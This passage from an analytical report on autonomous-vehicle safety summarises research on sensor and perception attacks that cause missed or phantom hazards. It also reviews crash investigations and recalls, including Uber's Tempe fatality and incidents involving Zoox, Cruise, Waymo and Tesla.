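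When the car ahead was missing from that list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 percent of highway runs ended in a collision, compared with none when the list was correct. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, because the software restarted its estimate of the hazard when the car reappeared. That delay uses up half of the 1.2 seconds. At 6 m/s², the hardest braking in the error-free runs, a car that brakes at a TTC of 1.2 seconds can avoid a collision at closing speeds of up to 52 km/h, but only up to 26 km/h if it brakes at 0.6 seconds.

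Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. We can't compare the 41.8 percent directly with the 27.3 percent, because the first counts brakings and the second counts crashes. The study doesn't report the number of rear-end collisions, but in 38.7 percent of the affected runs, headway, presumably that of the vehicle behind, fell below 1.2 seconds after false braking. That is too short for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react.

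Less drastic errors also changed the braking. When the software overestimated distances by 20 percent, the car braked about half a second late. When detections flickered, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in about half the runs.

The study added safeguards to the braking software and left the detection software unchanged. Checking that a detection persisted for three frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. A second rule slowed the car whenever detections became unstable, which cut highway collisions after an object vanished from detection from 27.3 to 9.4 percent but lengthened journeys by 6.8 percent. The persistence check worked because most of the phantoms were brief, but an attacker may be able to sustain one for longer.

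The exact percentages may be unreliable. The study reports emergency braking in 6.1 percent of the error-free runs, but the lowest TTC in those runs was 1.6 seconds, which should not have triggered a brake set to 1.2 seconds.

### Cruise control that misjudges the gap

A car can also detect the vehicle ahead but overestimate its distance. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues altered the camera images reaching OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system with more than 10,000 users. The changes were almost invisible to people but made the car ahead seem farther away, so the cruise control accelerated. In each simulated run, the deceived car approached a slower one at 60 mph (97 km/h).

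| Protection | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Simulated driver, with AEB off or using the same altered images | 82.6% |
| Simulated driver, with AEB using its own camera | 48.7% |

Automatic emergency braking made no difference when it relied on the deceived camera. With its own camera, it intervened in all 1,000 runs, but in nearly half of them it acted too late, because the attack had gradually changed the car's speed and distance and left too little room to brake.

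Zhou and colleagues also altered the acceleration commands but not the images. AEB then received a correct picture of the road and reduced collisions from 81.9 to 20.3 percent of runs. A false safe prediction can therefore be harder to stop than direct interference with the accelerator, because it can also mislead the emergency brake.

The result for the simulated driver depends on some odd assumptions. This driver responds 2.5 seconds after a warning, unexpected acceleration, a gap of less than about one car length, or visible flaws in the camera image on the car's display. In the most sensitive setting, the driver noticed the altered image every time and prevented every collision. Few real drivers would study the display that closely, so the model probably overestimates how many collisions inattentive drivers would prevent. It probably underestimates the number for drivers who watch the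 road, since they would probably brake long before the gap shrank to a car length.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the attack on a real Lexus running OpenPilot. With its cruise control set to 28 mph (45 km/h), the Lexus approached a mock car mounted on remote-controlled robots. Without the attack, the Lexus slowed to about 5 mph and followed the mock car. With the attack, it hit the mock car 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after the emergency system issued a warning. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react could not have intervened, but one who reacts in 0.75 seconds, as Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assume, would have had at least 0.75 seconds left to brake.

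Random noise in the same part of the image caused collisions in 0.7 percent of the unprotected simulations, compared with 3.5 percent for the carefully designed changes when they came at random times.

Zhou and colleagues found that compressing the images or reducing their colours weakened the attack only at settings that made the cruise control unsafe with unaltered images. Adding noise or smoothing the images did not stop the attack. Combining the camera with radar also failed to prevent collisions, perhaps because the software takes a weighted average of the two sensors' distance estimates, so a large camera error still shifts the result.

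A detector designed to resist altered images can do better. *AdROD* (2026) tested two versions of such a detector in simulated approaches to a stop sign that an attacker had tampered with. With both versions, the vehicle made every stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. One version brakes later than the other because it detects an attack only after the sign has disappeared for several frames, and this delay matters more at higher speeds.

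An attacker could also plant the error while the detection software is trained. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) corrupted 4 percent of the training examples so that the detector drew too small an outline around any car with a particular mark. Software that judges distance from the size of the outline then made an average error of 5.51 m instead of 1.67 m. If a car closing at 10 m/s overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead by 5.5 m, its calculated TTC reaches any threshold 0.55 seconds late. The experiment measured only distances, so it is unclear how many warnings would have come too late.

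### Phantoms in front of a real car

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, caused needless braking in a real car by placing mirrors beside its route. The mirrors redirected the lidar's pulses so that they appeared to come back from an object in the car's path. The car, an electric Kia running the full Autoware system, drove itself at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board. Its software classified the empty space as a vehicle with up to 74 percent confidence, and the planner stopped the car in every successful attack. The phantom object appeared well before a turn with some mirror arrangements, but with others it appeared only a few metres away and the car stopped abruptly.

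Harm was unlikely at 8 km/h, so Yahia and colleagues used a simulator to see what would happen with a vehicle behind. The deceived car braked from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the follower hit it in all three mirror arrangements listed. The researchers call this a high-speed collision. But if both cars were travelling at about 25 km/h, their relative speed at impact cannot have exceeded that, which is below the 30 km/h that Oboril and colleagues treat as the threshold for severe injury. A follower with a longer headway might have stopped in time.

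The mirrors could also hide an object. In one test, the software marked the position of a real traffic cone as clear road. The self-driving runs tested only phantom objects, so the experiment does not show whether the car would have driven into the cone.

The car's object detector used only lidar, and a camera or radar might have produced conflicting data. Yahia and colleagues discuss combining sensors, using thermal cameras and checking the properties of the returning light as defences, but note that each has practical limits.

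### False data from other vehicles

Cars that exchange sensor data can learn about hazards they cannot see, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry, but they then depend on data they often cannot check. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, simulated an attacker who is a legitimate member of such a network. The attacker's car sends data that shift the apparent position of a third vehicle by no more than half a metre per frame. Each shift looks like ordinary disagreement between sensors, but over several frames the shifts can cause the receiving car to predict a lane change that is not happening.

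On 9 of 12 clear roads, the deceived car braked for a vehicle that was staying in its own lane. On average it slowed by 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. This deceleration of about 3.3 m/s² is firm but much gentler than an emergency stop.

In the opposite experiment, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the false data made it appear to be out of the way. In 4 of 10 runs, the car delayed braking until TTC had fallen from 2.6 to below 1.5 seconds. A delay of that size is not dangerous by itself, because at 22 km/h, roughly the speed in these tests, a TTC of 1.5 seconds leaves 9 m, and a car can stop in less than 3 m. In the worst run, though, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was about 60 cm from the stopped vehicle.

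With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 43 and 95 percent for false braking and between 12 and 74 percent for delayed braking.

Existing defences detected at most about 13 percent of these attacks. Some check for objects that appear or disappear, and others average over the whole scene, so a half-metre shift barely changes the result. The team's defence checks only objects that could affect the car's path. If the shared data and the car's own sensor data differ on such an object, the defence compares the data each vehicle sent about that small area.

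This defence detected the attack in all 22 simulated drives, though its true detection rate could be as low as 87 percent. On a larger set of simulated recordings, it detected 58 to 84 percent of attacks when set to raise false alarms in 5 percent of harmless cases. On recordings from real vehicles, it detected only about half.

The car must also decide whether to use data it has flagged as suspect. If it ignores the data, it may miss a pedestrian whom only the other vehicle can see. The team left this problem to future work.

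In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) built a framework that traces how a false message affects the movement of the vehicle that receives it. They simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. In the attack runs, 374 of these could send false messages, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. In one encounter, a stationary vehicle reported that it was travelling at 46 m/s. The car behind accelerated from near standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h).

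The table shows some of the runs. Gaber and colleagues call a collision "attack-associated" if at least one of the vehicles was acting on a false message at the time.

| False messages about | All collisions | Attack-associated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 66 | 0 |
| Speed and forward motion | 105 | 17 |
| Identity, including ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Emergency braking and intersections | 60 | 1 |
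| All nine categories combined | 66 | 7 |

There were 66 collisions both in ordinary traffic and under the combined attack, but seven of those under the attack involved a vehicle that was acting on false information. Other collisions fell from 66 to 59, perhaps because the changes in speed altered which vehicles met. Near misses, which Gaber and colleagues define as encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, rose from 794 to 859.

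An association does not prove that the message caused the crash. Each type of attack also had only one run, so differences of a few collisions may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 39 extra collisions in the speed run. False reports of emergency braking led to only five speed commands in the run that targeted such warnings and two in the combined run.

The simulation also makes crashes far too easy. Even without an attack, there was one collision for every 28 vehicles. While a car followed commands based on messages, Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's check for a safe following speed, so the car could accelerate into a stationary vehicle directly ahead. A real car would normally have sensors and AEB to prevent this. The simulation also had no message security, but digital signatures would not solve the problem because they confirm who sent a message, not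 whether it is true.

### Earlier attacks and what followed

Several studies from 2020 to 2022 had already provoked both errors, mostly in simulation. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) suppressed a collision warning for half a second, long enough to make an avoidable crash unavoidable. It also triggered a false warning that made the driver brake, and a distracted driver 7 m behind hit the car. However, at their speed of 27 m/s, 7 m is a headway of only a quarter of a second. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) altered the apparent paths of other road users in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. This forced emergency braking in 75.2 percent of runs, compared with 2.3 percent when the target and timing were random. *Prediction-ADV* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) needed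 no access to the victim's car. A vehicle drove alongside in a slightly unusual way, which made the car predict a lane change and its planner request braking at 12 m/s², more than most cars can achieve. Training the prediction software on similar paths halved that figure. In 2022, Carrier Management reported an even simpler method, in which a team at the University of California, Irvine found that cardboard boxes and bicycles at the roadside could make the planners in Apollo and Autoware stop the car permanently. These objects were real, so the fault lay in overcautious planning.

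Later experiments, including those with the Lexus, the Kia and shared sensor data, have moved from simulation to physical tests and from single cars to networks. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, describes the first physical attack on trajectory prediction, in which objects placed around a parked car made driving software brake hard for the car.

Researchers have also begun to attack end-to-end models. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested models that produce written reasoning along with a driving path. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, but the effect differed between models. Some disturbances prevented a failure, because the model was already driving badly without them.

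### What an attacker would need

An attacker can place mirrors beside the road without access to the car, but generally needs malicious software or a device connected to the car to alter live camera images.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Where the test took place | What controlled the car | Rear-end collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* | Not modelled (errors inserted directly) | Simulation | AEB and cruise control | Not counted |
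| Zhou and colleagues | Live camera images | Simulation and real car | Driver-assistance system | Not counted |
| Yahia and colleagues | Objects beside the road | Real car and simulation | Full Autoware system (real car) | Simulation only |
| Zhang and colleagues, shared data | A car in the network | Simulation | Cruise control with trajectory prediction | Not counted |
| Gaber and colleagues | Cars that send messages | Simulation | Speed commands based on messages | Within total |

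The evidence is stronger for false safe predictions than for false danger signals. Most experiments measure whether a false safe prediction leads to a collision, but only whether a false danger signal makes the car brake. We therefore know that an attacker can cause needless braking, but we know very little about how often that braking would injure someone.

Measures of missed hazards can also be misleading if they count any braking as a success. In its physical trials, *RACF* (2026) counts a success only if the car brakes and stops at a safe distance.

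Other sensors might defeat many of the attacks. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against software that combines several kinds of sensor. Many of the attacks also require detailed knowledge of the victim's software, and weather, lighting or poor aim can make them fail.

The survey also finds that a laser phantom is difficult to create within 5 m of a modern lidar, although a close phantom is the most direct way to cause hard braking. An attacker can instead use a more distant phantom that appears to be moving into the car's path. The mirrors seem to avoid the limit because they reflect the lidar's own pulses.

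### Attacks in traffic

These experiments took place in simulators, on recorded data or under the researchers' control. When Zhou and colleagues drove the Lexus on a real road, they fed the altered images to a second copy of the software that did not control the car. The experiments therefore cannot show whether anyone has used such methods against a car in ordinary traffic.

Cruder interference has happened on public roads. In 2015 two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway while a journalist, who had agreed to the demonstration, was at the wheel. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Neither case involved a moving car that misjudged the risk of a collision.

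A subtler attack could be hard to recognise afterwards. According to Carrier Management, Qi Alfred Chen, who worked on the Irvine study, told the university that vehicles cannot tell whether an object was left on the road by accident or on purpose. Crash investigators could have the same problem, because an attacker may have removed a mirror before they arrive, and an altered camera image can look normal to them. They might need a copy of the original image to find the alteration.

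## Crash investigations of hazards judged safe

False safe predictions have also led to collisions in ordinary traffic, without any attack. The best-documented case is the Uber crash in Tempe, because the NTSB obtained the car's log of what it detected and predicted. Most other cases come from recall reports, which the companies write themselves and which are seldom longer than four pages.

### Tempe, from detection to impact

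At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the left where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The table, condensed from the NTSB's timeline, lists how the software interpreted the detections from then on.

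| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
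| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each change of classification erased the pedestrian's tracking history, so the software usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Neither prediction accounted for her walking across the road, so her predicted path did not cross the car's until 1.5 seconds before impact.

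At that point the software planned a path around her on the right. The path would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right. Three tenths of a second later she was directly ahead, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

Judging by the lane widths, the pedestrian walked roughly 9 m between detection and impact, at about 1.6 m/s. Simpler software that kept her successive positions and extended them in a straight line, as a basic AEB does, would probably have predicted the collision several seconds earlier, however it classified her.

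### The pause and the limit on abrupt braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this pause because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

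If the hazard remained after the pause, the car braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake at those limits just to make an impact less severe.

Uber had some reason to worry about sudden stops. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many of the rear-end crashes followed needless braking.

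However, the pause was poorly suited to the software's errors. A hazard that appears suddenly at close range may be a phantom, but it may also be a real object that the software had misjudged until then. The later the software corrected a false safe prediction, the more likely the car was to need emergency braking and so lose another second to the pause.

In Tempe, the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car still could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded the alert. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The woman died at the scene.

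The author calculated the following figures, which do not come from the investigation. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and had about 22 m left. Under constant braking, the impact speed is √(v² − 2ad), where v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance left. If deceleration instead builds up at 5 m/s³, the car covers 19.3t − 0.83t³ metres in t seconds and slows by 2.5t² m/s. It reaches the woman after 1.22 seconds, before its deceleration reaches 7 m/s².

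| Braking after the emergency is recognised | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No pause, braking builds up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| One-second pause, then 7 m/s² at once | 37 mph |
| No pause, braking builds up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² | 24 mph |
| No pause, 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |

Removing only the pause would have lowered the impact speed by about 4 mph, and removing only the limit on abruptness by about 2 mph. Removing both would have lowered it by 21 mph, so the limit mattered as well as the pause. The car would then have hit her with about a fifth of the actual crash energy. The last row is slightly optimistic because real brakes take a moment to build up force.

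The car could also brake harder than 7 m/s². At the 0.92 g that the Tempe police measured, it could have stopped in just under 21 m, about a metre short of her, though a delay of 0.1 seconds would have used up that metre. Within Uber's limits, it needed about 42 m to stop and had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

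After the crash, Uber removed the pause, raised the limit on abruptness to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when that would only soften an impact. The software now also kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber then simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. From that distance the car could have stopped at a comfortable rate of about 2.3 m/s², so better prediction would have made emergency braking unnecessary in this case.

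Uber reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. This is weak evidence about how the change would work on faster roads, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### The emergency brake that was switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and AEB could react to pedestrians and cyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

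Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, about a second and a half before the operator actually looked up. If the operator had not responded, AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations, braking delayed the car long enough for the woman to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

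These results probably overstate the system's performance. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also reports that the system could respond to pedestrians and cyclists only at speeds up to 43 mph, and could slow the car by at most 30 mph before hitting a cyclist (28 mph for a pedestrian). The test car was travelling at slightly more than 43 mph, so a reduction of 30 mph would have left it moving at at least 13 mph.

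Physical testing also supports the simulation's result, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same Volvo model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and written rules for conflicting brake commands so that Volvo's system could stay on.

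With that system off, the operator was the only backup. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

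The investigators accepted that a brief pause before braking might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but they objected that Uber had weakened several protections at once. It had suppressed emergency braking, switched off Volvo's automatic braking and, about five months before the crash, reduced the crew from two people to one.

### A car that was expected to pull out

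On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas after its software predicted that the car would keep moving when it was about to stop. Nobody was hurt. Uber's software had mostly made the opposite error, failing to predict that a moving person would keep moving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which Zoox submitted, describes a fault that arose when another vehicle crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then halted. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane, plan a path based on that movement, and be unable to respond in time.

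A prediction of this kind can be both a false danger signal and a false safe prediction. It places a car in a part of the road that will stay empty, and it wrongly implies that the space the car now occupies will soon be free. The planner may then route the robotaxi through that space while the car is still there.

A hypothetical example shows how such a collision could happen, since the recall report does not describe the planned path. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) is three seconds from a driveway where a car is edging out. The software predicts that the car will drive across and clear the lane in 2.5 seconds, so the robotaxi keeps its speed to pass behind it. Instead, the car stops with its front end in the lane. If the software corrects the prediction after two seconds, the robotaxi has 20 m left but needs 25 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so it hits the car at about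 9 m/s (20 mph).

At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a robotaxi that also has one second left after the correction would barely stop in time, since it has 15.6 m and needs 15.3 m. This may help explain why Zoox found that the fault caused a collision only above 40 mph. The prediction could be equally wrong at lower speeds, but the robotaxi would have enough room to stop.

A less confident prediction might have led the planner to slow down, because it would have allowed for the car staying where it was. But slowing for every car at the end of a driveway would cause needless braking, and Zoox has also had to recall software for that problem.

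The planner can also contribute to a crash by braking for a predicted movement that does not happen. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a robotaxi that was turning left when an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard in the middle of the intersection. The car continued straight and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

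Cruise argued that its software had chosen the less dangerous of two options, and the police put most of the blame on the speeding driver. But stopping would have protected the robotaxi only if the speeding car had turned. Cruise later determined that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

### Vehicles that move in two parts

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the collision to how the software predicted the movement of articulated vehicles. The car initially detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. Once the bus had moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front section from the car.

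The software kept estimating the hidden front section's motion and predicted that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that the front was moving forward, so it predicted the same for the rear section directly ahead of the car. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

Automated cars should normally keep tracking objects that become hidden. A car that lost track of a pedestrian whenever a van blocked its view would be dangerous, and Uber's software showed the danger of discarding tracking history. Cruise's software had a different fault. It gave more weight to an outdated estimate about something hidden than to the movement of something visible.

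In a similar case, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the two vehicles occupied parts of different lanes. The first robotaxi approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and the second robotaxi hit the pickup several minutes later. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo states that its software may have wrongly predicted how vehicles towed in this way would move.

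Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but the second collision shows how errors repeat across a fleet. Two human drivers will often judge the same odd sight differently, while two cars with the same software may well make the same mistake. The recall covered 444 vehicles. If a fault depends on a rare situation, the risk is highest where that situation lasts long enough for several of the fleet's cars to meet it.

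### Hazards that the vehicle treated as passable

A vehicle can hit a hazard even after locating it correctly and predicting that it will stay still. Waymo considered four conditions necessary for a collision like the one in May 2024, when a robotaxi hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The pole had to have a low damage score. It had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge marked on the map between it and the drivable surface. It also had to be in the robotaxi's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the robotaxi would avoid.

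Because of the last condition, a rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the collision. Such a fault can also stay hidden, because in many alleys the map or another object would keep the car away from the pole, and engineers would see the car behave correctly despite a wrong damage score.

In several cases from 2026, cars also had to judge whether they could proceed despite an obstacle. On April 20, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but continued at reduced speed. The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt.

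Slowing down helps with many uncertain hazards, but it helps less in deep water, where a car can lose control even if it enters slowly. The estimated risk was high enough to make the car slow down, but the rule applied to that estimate specified the wrong response.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo robotaxi that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025. The car then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm, when children could still have been crossing.

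Waymo has had more persistent trouble with closed motorway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, six robotaxis in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the vehicles had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, or both.

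Any planner that weighs penalties against each other can get its priorities wrong. If passing close to a lorry carries a penalty of 20 and crossing a line of cones into a closed lane carries a penalty of 10, the planner will enter the closed lane to get away from the lorry, even if it has recognised the cones. A false danger signal about the lorry would have the same effect, so an error about one hazard can make the car drive into another. The recall report does not say whether the other hazards in these events were real.

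Waymo had installed a remedy on all its driverless vehicles by June 29. The remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and reduced speed when a car might be in one. But at least eight more robotaxis entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software on November 6, and three more robotaxis entered closed lanes within days.

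California then barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. Days later, Waymo issued two further recalls, one for closed lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Driving into a closed lane is still clearly dangerous, because workers on foot may be in it and do not expect traffic there.

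### Cameras that cannot see

In the Tesla investigation, the failure seems to begin earlier, with detection. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes in conditions such as glare or airborne dust, including one that killed a person and another that caused an injury.

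When a camera's view deteriorates, the software can fail to detect a vehicle that is there. A planner that treats the lack of a detection as a clear road then makes a false safe prediction. Tesla's software is therefore supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In several of them, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

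Tesla began developing an update to this warning system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It presumably would not have in the other six, although a warning can fail to help for several reasons, such as the driver responding too late.

The investigation began in October 2024 and covered about 2.4 million vehicles. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese report based on the US site Electrek, gives the current number as about 3.2 million. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. In the latest reported step, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests on July 2, with a deadline of August 12. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Tesla began removing radar from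 its cars in 2021, so the document may show what its engineers expected cameras to miss.

### Sorting the cases by the step that failed

The remedies differ according to where in the chain the error began.

| Step that failed | Case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tesla, poor visibility | Update to the visibility warning; investigation open at last report |
| Classification and tracking | Uber, Tempe | Keep tracking history when the classification changes |
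| Predicting movement | Zoox, car at a driveway | Software update |
| Predicting movement | Cruise, articulated bus | Software update |
| Predicting movement | Waymo, towed pickup | Software update |
| Judging how harmful an impact would be | Waymo, utility pole | Software update and corrected maps |
| Choosing a response | Waymo, flooded road | Keep away from roads likely to flood, until a software remedy is ready |
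| Recognition or priorities | Waymo, closed lanes | Better recognition, higher priority and lower speed, followed by a further recall |

In most of these cases, the vehicle had detected the object it hit or should have avoided. More sensors would have done little to prevent the collisions with the bus or the pickup, which were clearly visible. The table may underrepresent detection errors, though, because companies can describe a prediction error more easily than an error in which the software recorded nothing.

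Some cases had more than one failure. Uber's software also did not account for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and because of its braking rules, the car barely slowed before impact once the software recognized the danger late. The case's row in the table shows where the error began, but correcting a later step might also have prevented the death.

Findings published so far from other investigations do not show whether the cars failed to detect a hazard or judged it safe. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the automated-car developer Avride after 16 crashes in Texas. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that some of the cars failed to slow for stopped vehicles or hit objects that partly blocked the lane. All had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. A car might hit such an object because its software did not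 detect the object, misjudged its width or predicted that the car would fit past it. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles over unsafe lane changes and merging, but those faults do not obviously explain the collisions with stationary objects.

### From a causal chain to a rate

A good case report can establish how a wrong estimate led to a collision. In Tempe, investigators could follow the error from one classification to the next, and Uber could rerun the scene with different software to see whether the outcome changed. Zoox used simulation to find the speed above which its fault caused a collision. Such tests are much stronger evidence that a misjudgment caused a crash than the fact that it came before the crash.

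A company's claim to have fixed a fault deserves more caution. Cruise released a software update two days after the bus collision and later said in its recall report that the problem would not recur, but the report does not describe how Cruise tested the update. Waymo's closed-lane remedy had a long trial on real roads, but cars kept entering closed lanes.

Case reports cannot show how often false safe predictions occur. They start from collisions and other conspicuous failures, so they omit cases where the software misjudged a hazard but the pedestrian stopped, the other driver swerved or the car corrected itself. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. To calculate a rate of missed hazards, we would also need to know how often someone had been crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, but the NTSB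 gives no count.

The 2022 report on Cruise's left-turn collision is unusual in giving the number of turns made, with one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. Because the estimate rests on a single incident, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 22,000 and one in 4.9 million. The figure also covers only incidents like this one, and the software may have mispredicted many other cars that were too far away to matter.

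Investigators found nine crashes, but the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

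## Defect investigations of needless braking

Needless braking usually ends without a collision, so it seldom leads to the kind of crash report that revealed the errors at Uber, Zoox and Waymo. Most of the evidence comes from drivers' complaints and companies' braking data. NHTSA gathers both when it investigates a possible defect. Since 2019 it has opened at least seven inquiries into needless braking by cars, robotaxis and lorries.

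### How an inquiry starts and ends

A sudden rise in owners' complaints to NHTSA led to the Tesla inquiry. Companies that run automated vehicles must report certain crashes, and those reports led to the Cruise and Zoox inquiries. Owners' complaints and field reports that manufacturers file under an early-warning programme prompted NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), an inquiry into two Honda models. The Nissan inquiry began with a petition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group.

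The first stage is a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA reviews the complaints and asks the manufacturer for data. If it still has concerns, it can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis. At that stage its staff also examine vehicles, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. Neither opening nor upgrading a case means NHTSA has found a defect.

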